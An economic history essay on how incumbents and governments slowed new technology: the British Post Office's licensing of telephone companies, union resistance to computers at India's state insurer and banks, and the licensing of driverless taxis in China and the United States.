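In Victorian Britain, a private firm could enter most industries without asking the government. But from December 1880, a company needed a licence from the Postmaster General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, to run a telephone exchange, which connected subscribers' lines to one another. The Post Office also ran the telegraph, and many of its telegraph customers could use a telephone instead. It was therefore a state producer (a government body that makes or sells a good or service) and also set the terms on which its competitors could trade.

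### The cost of the telegraph

Private companies had built Britain's telegraphs. In 1869 the government decided to buy them out, and Parliament gave the Post Office a monopoly. Kay (2014) reports in *Inventing telephone usage* that the purchase had cost nearly £11 million by 1891. Supporters had expected profits to repay the cost in about fifteen years. In an introduction to Webb's *The Development of the Telephone in Europe* (1910), the former MP Harold Cox wrote that profits stopped after two years, and that in most later years the telegraph did not earn the interest on its original capital. Cox put the loss by 1910 at over £1 million a year, including unpaid interest.

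Cox and the electrical engineer Webb were campaigning against state ownership, and they treated the losses as proof of bad management. Some of the losses came from deliberate policies. According to History of Information's *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized and Made Part of the British Post Office*, the Post Office kept prices low so that more people could afford telegrams. It also put the telegraph in every post office that issued money orders, whether or not there was enough business to pay for it.

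Losing telegraph traffic could leave the Post Office worse off even if that traffic was unprofitable, because wires, offices and clerks cost much the same when customers send fewer telegrams. Webb thought that officials should have been glad to lose it. Suppose a firm rents a telephone for £20 a year and sends 400 fewer telegrams at sixpence each. The Post Office loses £10 in revenue, but might save £3 on messengers and collect £2 in royalties from the telephone company, which leaves it £5 worse off. This resembles Arrow's replacement effect, except that most of the new revenue goes to the telephone company.

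The threat was real but limited. By Webb's account, the two services competed directly only over short distances, and their traffic generally grew together.

### How a telephone became a telegraph

Two companies, one using Alexander Graham Bell's patents and the other Thomas Edison's, opened London's first exchanges in August and September 1879. The Post Office sued, and the companies merged in May 1880 to form the United Telephone Company.

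The case, *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, depended on the law's definition of a telegraph, which included "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". The company argued that the telephone carried a voice by an entirely new process, unknown when Parliament passed the Act. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported the company, swearing in his *Legal Testimony* of 20 January 1880 that neither Bell's nor Edison's instrument was properly a telegraph. After a five-day hearing, the court ruled for the Post Office on 20 December 1880.

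Parliament could not have meant the monopoly to stop the telephone, which did not yet exist. According to Webb, Post Office witnesses had told a parliamentary committee that they did not want a monopoly, and the committee had advised against one. The monopoly clause was added later, as the bill passed through Parliament.

After its victory, the Post Office licensed telephone exchanges rather than banning them. The companies agreed not to appeal, and BT's *Private and municipal telephone companies* dates the resulting licence to 1 January 1881. It ran for 31 years, until 31 December 1911, and Webb reports that it contained no terms for what would happen to the service afterwards. The companies had to pay the Post Office 10 percent of their gross receipts from exchange business. The first licences covered only small areas. After criticism in Parliament and the press, the Post Office began to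 license companies for the whole country.

The royalty was a tax on revenue, so the company owed it whether or not it made a profit. If a subscription cost £20 and the service cost £16 to provide, the royalty took half of the £4 profit. If the company cut the price to £10 and its costs to £8.50, the royalty took two-thirds of the profit. The royalty therefore took the largest share of profit from cheap service with a thin margin. The Postmaster General confirmed in Parliament that the company even owed the royalty on what it charged for moving a subscriber's telephone (Hansard, 1911). Cox says that until about 1909 the Post Office counted the royalty as telegraph revenue.

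Officials could have done more harm by refusing licences altogether. In the 1880s the Post Office taxed the telephone instead of blocking it, roughly as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of a secure monopolist. But it also ran some exchanges of its own and kept the right to decide how far its competitors could grow.

### Streets and trunk lines

Telephone companies needed wayleaves, or permission to run wires over or under other people's property. The Post Office had legal powers to lay its lines. The companies asked Parliament several times for similar powers, but the government opposed their bills, so the companies had to negotiate with individual landowners and with the local authorities that controlled the streets.

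Webb accuses the London County Council and the City Corporation of holding back London's telephones by refusing to allow underground cables, which gave better service than overhead wires. Councils also had ordinary reasons to object to both. Kay describes complaints that overhead wires were ugly and dangerous, and digging up a street to lay cables inconvenienced everyone who used it.

By 1892 the National Telephone Company, which had been absorbing the other firms since 1889, had trunk lines linking many towns. It and a new competitor asked Parliament for wider powers. According to *A History of the British Post Office (BPO)*, the Postmaster General, Sir James Fergusson, opposed both bills on 22 March 1892 and announced that the state would buy the National's trunk lines. The company would keep only local service, in areas that new licences would define. Complaints about the quality of the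 company's service were among the reasons for the decision. Webb adds that officials had seen long-distance calls taking traffic from the telegraph.

The Post Office took over the trunk network on 4 April 1896 (Archives Hub, *Post Office and British Telecommunications Public Corporations*). The company believed that in return the government would protect its local business from competition. The written agreement contained no such promise, and in 1898 official witnesses denied that anyone had made one.

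The Post Office then charged threepence for a trunk call of up to 25 miles and sixpence for up to 50. The average call cost 5.9 pence, slightly less than the sixpenny minimum for a telegram. Officials who had worried about losing telegraph customers were now attracting those customers to their own telephone lines. This suggests they had objected less to the telephone than to another organisation collecting the money, although politicians also liked low prices.

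### Municipal telephones and nationalisation

Glasgow's city council was in much the same position as the Post Office, because it wanted to run its own telephone system and controlled the streets that the National needed for its cables. In 1897 it complained to the Treasury about the company's poor service. The commissioner who investigated found that the council had itself prevented improvements by refusing to allow underground lines.

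The council succeeded two years later, when the Telegraph Act of 1899 allowed councils to obtain licences. R. W. Hanbury, a Treasury minister who spoke for the Post Office in the House of Commons, favoured competition. The Act also gave the Post Office £2 million to build a system in London. Webb thought the main object was to reduce the value of the National's business before the state took it over.

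Only six councils opened telephone systems, and four soon sold them. Glasgow spent over £360,000 on its system between 1901 and 1906, then sold it to the Post Office for £305,000. Hull did better by threatening to make the National Telephone Company remove its underground lines, then letting them stay in return for a free connection between the two systems.

In London, Post Office officials did not want the price war that Hanbury had planned. In 1901 they agreed with the National to charge the same rates, connect the two systems and buy the company's London plant when its licence ended. A 1905 agreement extended the purchase to the rest of the country. The Post Office took over the National's system on 1 January 1912, the day after the licence expired.

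The approaching deadline gave the company less reason to invest. Suppose an underground cable costs £1,000 and earns £100 a year after running costs. A cable laid at the start of 1892 would earn £2,000 before the licence ended, but one laid at the start of 1902 would earn only £1,000, which would repay its cost but leave no interest. Laying the later cable would make sense only if the company expected the state to pay a fair price for it. The 1905 agreement should have helped, but in 1910 Webb was still complaining that uncertainty about repayment discouraged investors.

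### What each side wanted

The Treasury was mainly concerned with public money. Taxpayers had paid for the telegraph, and any revenue it lost to the telephone would increase the amount they had to cover. Buying the telephone companies early would have solved this but would have required another large sum. Webb says the government often considered a purchase but kept putting it off because the business was growing so fast, which raised the price each year.

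Post Office officials had reason to protect their department as well as its budget. Webb accuses them of "sleepless jealousy", but he was hardly neutral, and their record is mixed. William Preece, a Post Office engineer, gave the first successful demonstration of the telephone in Britain in 1877. But in 1895 Arnold Morley, the Postmaster General, still called the telephone a luxury. The officials who reached an agreement with the National in London were less hostile to it than Hanbury was.

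Councils wanted control of their streets, and a few also wanted to run a telephone business. Most councils ignored the 1899 Act, which allowed them to run one, so this ambition does not explain obstruction in the country as a whole.

The National Telephone Company and its predecessors wanted high prices and no competitors. In the 1880s they held the main patents, so even a licensed competitor had trouble finding a telephone it could legally use. In 1882 a trade journal concluded that the companies preferred a few customers at high rates to many at low ones. The United Telephone Company also charged the regional companies it had set up a fee to use its patents. The companies began to merge in 1889, when the patents were about to expire.

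### How far Britain lagged

The table gives telephones per 1,000 people. The 1910 figures are Webb's totals divided by populations from the censuses of 1910 and 1911. The other figures come from Guinchard's *Sweden* (1914), a statistical handbook, and from an answer in Hansard (1926).

| Date | Britain | Germany | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1910 | 13 | 14 | 31 | 76 |
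| Start of 1913 | 16 | 19 | 39 | No figure |
| 1925–26 | 33 | 39 | 69 | 142 |

Webb's own figure for the United States in 1910 was 87, but he assumed a population of 80 million when it was about 92 million.

In telephones per head, Britain was well behind Sweden and far behind the United States, but close to Germany. Nationalisation did not worsen Britain's position relative to the United States. Britain had about a sixth as many telephones per head as the United States in 1910 and nearly a quarter as many by the mid-1920s. The British figure in the last row may be up to eighteen months newer than the others, which would slightly overstate Britain's relative position.

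The American lead was also fairly recent. The 2010 Purple Motes blog article *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* puts the United States well behind Sweden, Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand in 1893, when Bell's patents still protected a private monopoly. The patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and many independent companies entered the market. Around 1900, according to *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, New York had 150 telephones per 10,000 people, while Berlin, which had a state monopoly, had 218. By 1914 the United States had more than twice as many telephones per head as Sweden.

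Webb credits this growth to the unified management of the Bell companies. Purple Motes credits competition, which fits the timing better because Bell's managers were also in charge before 1893, when growth was much slower.

### The argument over delay

The historian Charles Perry argued in 1977 that the Post Office and the Treasury held back the telephone. In his account, officials protected the telegraph's revenue, regarded the telephone as a luxury and encouraged wasteful competition by licensing several companies. Kay calls this the "delay thesis" and rejects it for the years up to 1893.

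Kay objects to treating the American record as normal and looking for what made Britain different. He also argues that people had good reasons not to want a telephone. The letter post was cheap, and a London columnist complained in 1882 that letters already arrived every two hours. Londoners could hire messengers for short distances. Letters and telegrams left a written record, while telephones were often hard to hear and awkward to use.

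Kay's research makes one piece of Perry's evidence look much weaker. In January 1880 John Tilley, the secretary of the Post Office, reported that he could not make out a word on an Edison telephone. Perry took this as a sign of hostility. Kay points out that the receiver was very loud and that the user had to keep turning a handle throughout the call, so Tilley's report was probably accurate.

Not all users wanted a larger network. Some subscribers opposed lower rates that would have brought in smaller customers, arguing that they needed a more efficient service instead. Other users needed only a private wire, such as one between an office and a warehouse. These lines did not require a licence, so Post Office policy cannot explain why their owners did not join an exchange.

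But weak demand is only part of the explanation, because demand grew when prices fell. In Aberdeen in 1883, the National had to cut its rates under threat from a local competitor, and the exchange then grew very rapidly. After the main patents expired, a new company in Manchester, the Mutual, charged less, which led to lower rates around the country. Many people evidently wanted a telephone but not at the companies' usual price. The companies could have charged less in the 1880s without a change in the law, though the royalty made this less attractive.

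Kay's study ends in 1893, so it does not clear the government of blame for the slow growth that followed. By then the patents had expired and telephones worked better. The government had refused the companies wider powers and was taking over the trunk lines, and the licence had less than twenty years left. Official policy is therefore a stronger explanation for slow growth after 1892 than before.

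### The test from Sweden and Germany

State ownership alone does not explain Britain's lag, since Germany's state-run system did better. The German Imperial Post Office refused from the start to let a private company run telephones, and paid off the organisers of one that had begun work. Yet Germany had slightly more telephones per head than Britain in 1910 and about a fifth more in 1913. In *Public Ownership of Telephones on the Continent of Europe*, Holcombe (1911) describes how the German telegraph authorities themselves promoted the telephone. They collected the revenue from both services, as the British Post Office did on trunk lines after 1896.

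German governments had built their own telegraphs, largely for military and political reasons, so they did not have to buy out a private industry. Britain's purchase debt may therefore have made its officials more protective of the telegraph, but it can't be the main explanation for differences across Europe. France also had a state-built telegraph, and in 1913 its state telephone monopoly provided only 7 telephones per 1,000 people. Switzerland, which also had a state monopoly, had 23.

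The Swedish state was an even more successful producer. It bought two large networks in the far south in 1883 and 1884, built lines to help the fishing industry on the west coast, and opened a 500-kilometre line between Stockholm and Gothenburg in 1889. Guinchard shows that its network grew from about 5,000 telephones in 1890 to 159,000 in 1913, while the average subscription fell from 88 kronor a year to about 49. By the end of 1913, the state alone had about 28 telephones per 1,000 Swedes, well above the British figure for all telephones.

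Unlike the British Post Office, the Swedish state faced strong private competition in Stockholm. The Stockholm company had about 74,000 telephones, and in 1913 the city had 228 telephones per 1,000 people, compared with 62 in Berlin and 34 in London. Geography helped, since Stockholm stands on islands and a call could save a long trip, but it does not explain why the state network grew so quickly in the rest of the country.

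Two statistical studies compare more countries. Wallsten (2001), in *Ringing in the 20th Century*, used European data from 1892 to 1914 and adjusted for differences in income. State monopolies had substantially fewer telephones than private monopolies. Countries where licences let the state take over a company's assets also had fewer telephones and higher prices. Wallsten (2005), in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation*, found more telephones and lower prices where companies competed and governments did not threaten to take their property. Whether a state ran the telegraph was the best predictor of whether it would control the telephone.

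These are averages, so Germany and Switzerland can be exceptions to the first result. The results also don't prove that competition caused the growth, because governments that allowed competition may have been friendlier to business in other ways. But the finding about licences fits Britain closely. The National Telephone Company owned most of the country's telephones, but everyone knew when it would lose the right to run them. The Post Office would write the company's rules until that date and then buy its telephones.

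## Computers in India's state-owned banks and insurers

The managers of India's state-owned insurers and banks wanted computers, but their clerks resisted. This differed from Britain, where the officials who ran the telegraph tried to limit the spread of the telephone.

India's five-year plans, which began in 1951, steered public investment, and larger private firms needed licences to expand. But farmers, traders and most manufacturers sold in markets, so India did not have central planning in the Soviet sense. The state did own most of the financial sector. It nationalised life insurance in 1956 to form the Life Insurance Corporation (LIC), then took over 14 large private banks in 1969 and six more in 1980. Indian unions, unlike Soviet ones, were independent of the state and could strike.

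### The Life Insurance Corporation's two computers

LIC already used punched-card machines to issue premium notices and work out agents' commission, but its business was outgrowing them. In 1964 it decided to buy computers, and it imported two. According to the Lok Sabha's *Electronic Computers for L.I.C* (1966), an answer in the lower house of parliament, LIC installed one in Bombay in November 1965 and expected to install the other in Calcutta by the end of 1966.

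The All India Insurance Employees' Association called a one-day strike for 25 November 1966. The Lok Sabha's *Proposed Strike by LIC Employees* (1966) records members questioning the finance minister, Sachindra Chaudhuri, the day before. He said the computers would remove 383 jobs over three years and create 225, a net loss of 158, while LIC was adding about 1,500 jobs a year. He also said no employee would be dismissed, lose pay or have to move to another city. The union believed that 30,000 of LIC's 40,000 employees would become redundant.

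Part of the gap came from what each side was counting. Chaudhuri's figure covered three years and two offices, which handled about 2 million of LIC's 12 million policies. At the same rate across all the policies, computers would have removed about 2,300 jobs, or 6 percent of the workforce. The union evidently expected computers to take over much more of the clerks' work. A member who supported the union said that the Bombay machine could handle 3 million policies and that LIC planned to use it for only 800,000.

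LIC invited the union to talks five times. The union would attend only if the agenda included scrapping the computers, and Chaudhuri refused because he thought that decision belonged to LIC or the government. Several members replied that a 1958 agreement between government, employers and unions required employers to give notice of automation and discuss it first. If the two sides could not agree, the matter was supposed to go to adjudication or arbitration. Chaudhuri said he would have to look up the agreement. His successor, Morarji Desai, told the Lok Sabha (1967) that he saw no reason to reconsider.

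The union did stop the computer in Calcutta. In *Re threatened strike by L.I.C. employees* (1968), a debate in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, a member from West Bengal described employees keeping watch day and night to prevent the installation. *Thinking Together* (2003), published in the Communist Party of India (Marxist) weekly *People's Democracy*, credits the union with the victory. In Business Standard's *40 years ago...And now*, Mathur, who worked for LIC, recalls that the company sent a computer to Calcutta but the state's communist government did not let it use the machine. The state government cannot have been the only obstacle, since West Bengal was under direct rule from Delhi during the 1968 debate.

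### Why a guarantee was not enough

Chaudhuri had offered LIC's employees nearly everything that a theory of compensating losers would recommend, and they went on opposing the computers.

Some members of parliament doubted Chaudhuri's assurance about jobs. They pointed to Caltex, an oil company that had reportedly given a similar assurance and then found many of its employees surplus within two or three years. Chaudhuri answered that the law did not let the government interfere when private companies dismissed people. The government had more control over the Life Insurance Corporation (LIC) because the state owned it, and in March 1969 it told the Lok Sabha (1969) that LIC's computers had led to no dismissals.

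The guarantee also did not protect people who hoped to work for LIC later. Bhupesh Gupta, a communist member of the upper house, was willing to assume that nobody would be dismissed, but objected that computers would still reduce the number of jobs while unemployment was rising. Secure jobs were scarce. In a Lok Sabha (1967) debate, a member spoke of a reported 10,000 job losses at Poona, Kirkee and other places, thousands more in railway electrification and 2,000 at the manufacturer Mahindra and Mahindra. Bassett writes in *Foreign Computers in 1960s India* that unions called the computer a "job-eater", drew on information from the United States and Europe, and campaigned for laws against it.

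The recruitment figures gave this argument some support. In the 1968 debate, a member said that LIC had hired only about 256 third-grade employees in 1967. Desai still spoke of 1,500 new posts a year, but he also explained that LIC absorbed surplus staff at overstaffed branches and recruited fewer people. Applicants therefore bore part of the burden of protecting existing employees. The computers may have had little to do with the drop in hiring, since LIC would also have needed fewer recruits if branches were already overstaffed.

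The union also wanted a say in the decision. People's Democracy argues that communists do not oppose new technology as such, and that the Calcutta struggle was about job losses and the reckless use of computers. This defence was written 37 years later, by which time the union had accepted computers at LIC, but in 1966 the union had asked LIC to scrap them. By 1968 LIC was also withdrawing a temporary cost-of-living allowance and had stopped recognising the union, so the anger in Calcutta was not only about computers.

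### The reformers' case and the 1972 committee

Chaudhuri argued mainly that LIC, whose policyholders had been complaining, could not improve its service much further without mechanising its paperwork. Other reformers thought automation would eventually create jobs. According to an editorial in The Hindu, a study team under N. M. Tidke, the labour minister of Maharashtra, argued that India could not create enough jobs in the long run without some automated production.

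The government cautiously supported the reformers. It was short of foreign currency, and Bassett notes that it put heavy duties on computers and made buyers guarantee that they would earn foreign exchange. The Labour Ministry screened every application to import a computer and consulted the unions. Jaisukhlal Hathi, the labour minister, told the Rajya Sabha that the government approved a computer only if the unions agreed or it was satisfied that nobody would be dismissed. A record in Abhilekh Patal, the online catalogue of India's National Archives, shows that there was no ban in 1968.

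Computers did spread in other organisations. The Public Accounts Committee's *Department of Electronics* (1976), a parliamentary report, counts 217 in India by August 1974, many of them in government departments and state-owned companies. That was very few compared with the Soviet Union, which had about 5,500 in 1970. The committee also found that the railways' computers were often idle and did routine accounting that clerks could have done by hand. The unions' doubts about the need for computers were therefore sometimes justified.

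After the Calcutta protests, the government appointed a committee on automation, chaired by the economist V. M. Dandekar, with employers and trade unionists as members. *Report of the Committee on Automation* (Dandekar, Ramanujam and colleagues, 1972) described two opposing views of the computer, that it promised an age of plenty and that it was "an unmitigated curse". According to People's Democracy, the committee recommended that employers negotiate with unions before introducing computers. The finance minister confirmed to the Lok Sabha (1972) that the committee had not recommended a powerful new computer that LIC might have installed in Ahmedabad. Computerisation at LIC sped up only in the 1980s.

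The union's forecast was wrong. LIC had more than 100,000 employees in the 2000s, long after computers had become normal there. But its business had also grown enormously, and nobody could have promised the clerks that growth in 1966.

### What the bank unions agreed to

The state-owned banks expanded quickly after 1969, mostly by hiring more people. Few had their own computers in the early 1980s, and several rented computer time for jobs such as payroll. On 8 September 1983, three unions and 58 banks signed an agreement that covered computers among other subjects, according to the Lok Sabha's *Written Answers* (1984). A second agreement followed on 29 March 1987. The main terms below come from the *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989), published by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. A voucher is a slip that records one transaction.

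| | 1983 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at branches | Accounting machines with memory, for deposits, loans, the general ledger and payroll | The same tasks, but each machine stood alone and did only one of them |
| Rural and semi-urban branches | Only for management information, unless the branch had more than 15 clerks | None |
| Other branches | No minimum workload listed | At least 1,000 vouchers a day, or 750 in smaller banks |
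| Maximum number | One large computer per bank in each city or town | 3,500 branch machines by September 1987 and 5,700 by September 1989 |
| What employees received | No dismissals, and work in the same city or town for anyone displaced | 350 rupees a month extra for machine operators and 245 for staff who encoded cheques |

The 1983 agreement also let banks use computers for clearing cheques, foreign exchange and other work away from the counter. Both agreements allowed a bank to go further if its own union consented.

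Clerks typed deposits and withdrawals into the branch machines, which updated the balances and calculated the interest. The 1987 agreement described these as electronic accounting machines "other than computers". By the end of that year the official specification was an IBM-compatible personal computer with 256 kilobytes of memory, so the machines differed from computers mainly in name.

The agreement also set each machine's workload at about 400 current-account vouchers a day, or 2,200 savings accounts. A branch with 1,200 current-account vouchers a day and 6,600 savings accounts would need six machines, and probably six operators, even if a shared system could have done the work with fewer.

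The cash payments were modest. With one operator for each of the 5,700 machines, the allowance would have cost the banks about 24 million rupees a year in total. Banks chose the operators by an aptitude test, so most clerks received no extra money. They did get job security and a limit on how quickly their work could change. The limit answered Gupta's 1968 objection, because slow mechanisation left more room to recruit new clerks as business grew.

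### How far the unions slowed the banks

C. Rangarajan, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, chaired two committees on bank computers. The 1991 Project's *Report of the Committee on Mechanization of the Banking Industry* summarises the first committee's 1984 report, which proposed to mechanise 2,500 busy branches by 1987 and another 6,000 by 1989. This would have taken 30,000 machines, but the 1987 agreement allowed 5,700.

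By September 1989 the banks had installed 4,776 machines, of which only 3,409 were in live use. That was 11 percent of the number first planned and 60 percent of the number the unions allowed. For the industry as a whole, the unions' limit was not the main obstacle by then, since the banks had installed fewer machines than it permitted. Some banks may still have reached their own quotas, because the agreement divided the total according to deposits.

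It probably mattered more before 1987. The Reserve Bank of India attributes the early delays to poor infrastructure and a dispute over what the 1983 agreement meant. It reports that installation sped up in the two years before September 1989.

When the second Rangarajan committee asked banks what had gone wrong, they listed ten difficulties. One was union resistance, and the others included faulty software, poor support from suppliers, cramped branches, erratic electricity and a shortage of trained staff. The banks may have played down the unions' part because they would soon have to bargain with them again. But the Reserve Bank of India (1984) had already warned that a lack of trained people and infrastructure could seriously delay the programme.

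Officials who wanted computers could delay them as much as the unions that opposed them. The 1983 agreement allowed each bank a large computer at its head office, and the first committee assumed in its training estimates that there would be about 25 of these by 1989, but the banks had two. The Reserve Bank and the banks had set up one committee on specifications in 1985, another in 1986 and then a third to test machines and approve three Indian suppliers. Government rules also required computers that could work in both Hindi and English, which banks said would add to costs and delays.

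### Wider agreements and new private banks

The second committee wanted to computerise all the work of 2,000 to 2,500 busy branches, out of the state banks' 39,000, between 1990 and 1994. Ministers told the Lok Sabha (1990) that the banks would consult the unions first. By March 1993, 2,303 branches had a total of 6,249 ledger machines (Reserve Bank of India, 1993). The number of branches was close to the target, but a few ledger machines in each branch fell far short of computerising all its work.

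In October 1993 the banks and unions signed a wider agreement that allowed fully computerised branches and networks between them. Around the same time the government let new private banks into the market. HDFC Bank, ICICI Bank and several others opened from 1994 with computers throughout, with no old ledgers to convert or earlier union agreements to renegotiate. State banks now risked losing their best city customers. The Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption body, added to the pressure by telling state banks to computerise 70 percent of their business by January 2001. About 70 percent of state-bank branches were fully computerised by 2005, and about 95 percent by 2009.

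It is hard to say how much of this was due to competition. Computers and telephone lines were also becoming cheaper and better, and the unions had signed the 1993 agreement before most of the new banks opened.

Employment in the state banks eventually fell, from more than 850,000 at the end of the 1990s to roughly 750,000 in 2005. Most of the reduction came from a voluntary retirement scheme in 2000–01, in which about 100,000 people accepted a payment to leave. The banks wanted to cut costs as well as paperwork, so computers explain only some of the departures. The unions had been right to associate computers with fewer bank jobs, but the decline came much later than they had feared and without mass dismissals.

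In the banks, bargaining mostly settled the terms for introducing computers. The unions had to accept the machines in principle, but in return they won job security, small allowances and influence over where the machines went, how many there were and how much work each one did. The two sides loosened these limits over time. At LIC's Calcutta office, bargaining never properly began, because the union wanted to discuss whether to have the computer at all and the government would discuss only its consequences. LIC ended up with a machine it could not use.

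### What the delay cost customers

Computerised clearing cut the time needed to clear a cheque sent between Bombay, Delhi, Calcutta and Madras from as long as four weeks to about one by 1989. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a three-week delay cost a trader waiting for 10,000 rupees about 58 rupees. The unions bear little of the blame for the delay, since the 1983 agreement had allowed computers for clearing.

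The limits on branch machines affected customers. Each machine handled one kind of account, so someone with a savings account and a loan might have to queue at two counters. The second Rangarajan committee wanted customers to be able to use any free counter, which required the machines to share information. Under the 1987 agreement, a bank needed a separate deal with its own union before it could connect them.

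More of the permitted machines would not have helped customers much. In the committee's survey, banks and other institutions said computerisation had improved bookkeeping considerably but service only slightly. Some customers complained about slow machines and breakdowns. Most rural customers probably lost little from the ban on machines in their branches, because only 6 to 7 percent of state-bank branches handled more than 750 vouchers a day.

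Even without the restrictions, banks could not have built good networks much earlier. In 1989 the Reserve Bank of India considered local networks of personal computers too new to use on a large scale, and reliable telephone lines were available only in major centres. The restrictions therefore harmed customers more in the early 1990s than in the 1980s. City customers lost the most, because their branches had the longest queues and the best telephone lines.

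## Driverless taxis and AI in public offices

A driverless taxi does the driver's whole job, whereas the ledger machines in India's banks still needed clerks to run them. Drivers have protested in China and the United States, and in both countries a company needs government permission to put the cars on the road.

China no longer has Soviet-style central planning. Its driverless taxi companies raise money from investors and decide what to build. The officials who license them do not face competitive elections, as American governors and city councillors do, but they do have to worry about strikes and unrest.

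### How Chinese cities license driverless taxis

City governments issue permits for driverless taxis, and national ministries can step in. Shanghai expanded its permits slowly. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025), the city issued China's first licence plates for testing self-driving vehicles in March 2018, for a single 5.6-kilometre stretch of road. In July 2024 it let four companies carry passengers without a driver. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025) explains that the companies could not charge for rides until the city introduced a second kind of licence a year later, and that even then some cars carried a safety employee in the passenger seat.

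The first paid driverless rides therefore came more than seven years after the first test plates. The delay is weak evidence of officials' motives, because the cars weren't ready in 2018 and a regulator who cared only about safety might have moved just as slowly.

Other cities moved faster. By August 2024 at least 19 were testing driverless taxis or buses, and seven allowed tests with no human monitor, according to a Reuters article in Khaleej Times. Reuters thought China was more aggressive than the United States in approving trials.

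### Wuhan's drivers and the freeze of late 2024

Apollo Go, the internet company Baidu's driverless taxi service, made the central Chinese city of Wuhan its largest driverless zone. Drivers there called its cars "stupid radishes", a pun on the brand's Chinese name, and complained that they caused traffic jams. Reuters reported in Business Reporter that China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier. Many people had started driving because they could not find other work. In July 2024 the threat to drivers' jobs became one of the most searched topics on Chinese social media.

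The number of jobs at risk was still small. Reuters reported thousands of driverless taxis across the country. If there were 5,000, and each did the work of two drivers by running day and night, they would replace 10,000 drivers, or about one in 700 ride-hailing drivers. But Wuhan had far more than its share of the cars, and drivers could see that the fleets were growing.

*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, provides the most direct evidence that Chinese officials acted because of jobs. It reports that Wuhan residents protested in 2024 because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs, and that regulators froze approvals for several months late that year "to calm public sentiment". Permits resumed in early 2025. Bloomberg does not quote an official on the reason for the freeze, and no regulator seems to have given it publicly.

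A magazine article, *(Robots) serve the people*, adds that city officials responded to the Wuhan protests by telling Baidu to stop publicising its driverless taxi figures. Since this could not have saved anyone's job, it suggests that the officials were more worried about angry drivers than about employment. The short freeze also fits this explanation, because the drivers' prospects were no better when it ended. Shleifer and Vishny's theory, in which politicians want high employment, allows for such a motive.

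The article also notes that officials are happy to see machines take over dangerous, badly paid work that few young people want. But tech platforms employ about 22 million people in ride-hailing and delivery, many of them young migrants from the countryside, and these workers have been better at organising strikes and protests.

Some Chinese scholars wanted the government to go further. Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, argued that creating jobs should come before technological progress, according to China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment*. The government has not adopted that position. In 2026 the labour ministry acknowledged that AI was replacing some workers and promised to issue a document on AI and employment later that year. The South China Morning Post described the document as the central government's first systematic response.

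### The Wuhan outage and the second freeze

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's streets. The police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, so the passenger called customer service and got out. Apollo Go suspended its service citywide the next day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes the failure and its aftermath.

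In April, three national agencies met officials from cities with driverless vehicles and told them to review safety. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, begin new trials or enter new cities. Services with existing permits continued outside Wuhan. All this comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, and the ministries did not comment, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*.

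This freeze looks much more like a safety measure than the first one did. It followed a visible failure and came with a safety review, and cities gradually began issuing permits again after the review ended in late June, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. The freeze stopped even companies whose cars had not failed from expanding, which happened to suit taxi drivers. But those companies might have had similar weaknesses, and officials could not know without checking.

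Some cities were preparing to expand the technology even during the freeze. In May Shenzhen revised its local law on driverless vehicles, and Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) gives 1 July as the date the new rules take effect. Later that month the company Momenta announced it had permission to test its taxis there, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).

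Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only to outlying districts. In one of them, Caidian, customers could order a car but waited a long time without getting one. Restarting on quiet roads is sensible after a breakdown, but it also takes the fewest fares from taxi drivers, so the choice of districts does not show which concern mattered more. The city's transport bureau had promised to publish the results of its investigation, but by early September Apollo Go had not disclosed what caused the fault.

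### Chinese fleets and permits in late 2026

Apollo Go had hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen Chinese cities in April 2026, according to Bloomberg. FintecDaily reported that each Apollo Go car in Wuhan averaged up to 20 trips a day at the peak and earned more than it cost to run. Baidu reported in its second-quarter results that the service covered 28 cities worldwide and had driven more than 350 million kilometres, over 240 million of them fully driverless.

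In October, Guangzhou allowed the carmaker Xpeng to run driverless taxis throughout the city. Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*, reports that customers would at first need an invitation code. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) adds that Xpeng may charge passengers, and that companies regard this licence as the last big test before full commercial approval. The same month, a Volkswagen joint venture received a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over. It therefore threatens drivers' jobs much less than Xpeng's Level 4 taxis, which need nobody at the wheel.

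China's national safety standards for autonomous vehicles will apply from 1 July 2027. They cover vehicles with and without a human backup driver and require a way to override and switch off the automated system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This requirement does not protect taxi drivers' incomes, so it is easy to classify as a safety rule.

Chinese officials have slowed driverless taxis twice, once mainly to calm drivers and once mainly because the cars had failed. Both times they resumed issuing permits within months. Bloomberg describes the government as weighing safety concerns and anger over lost jobs against its wish to beat the United States in the technology. That wish may explain why neither freeze lasted long, much as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of rulers with a foreign rival.

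### New York and Massachusetts

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in ten American cities by June 2026, but not in New York. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes its absence there to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions.

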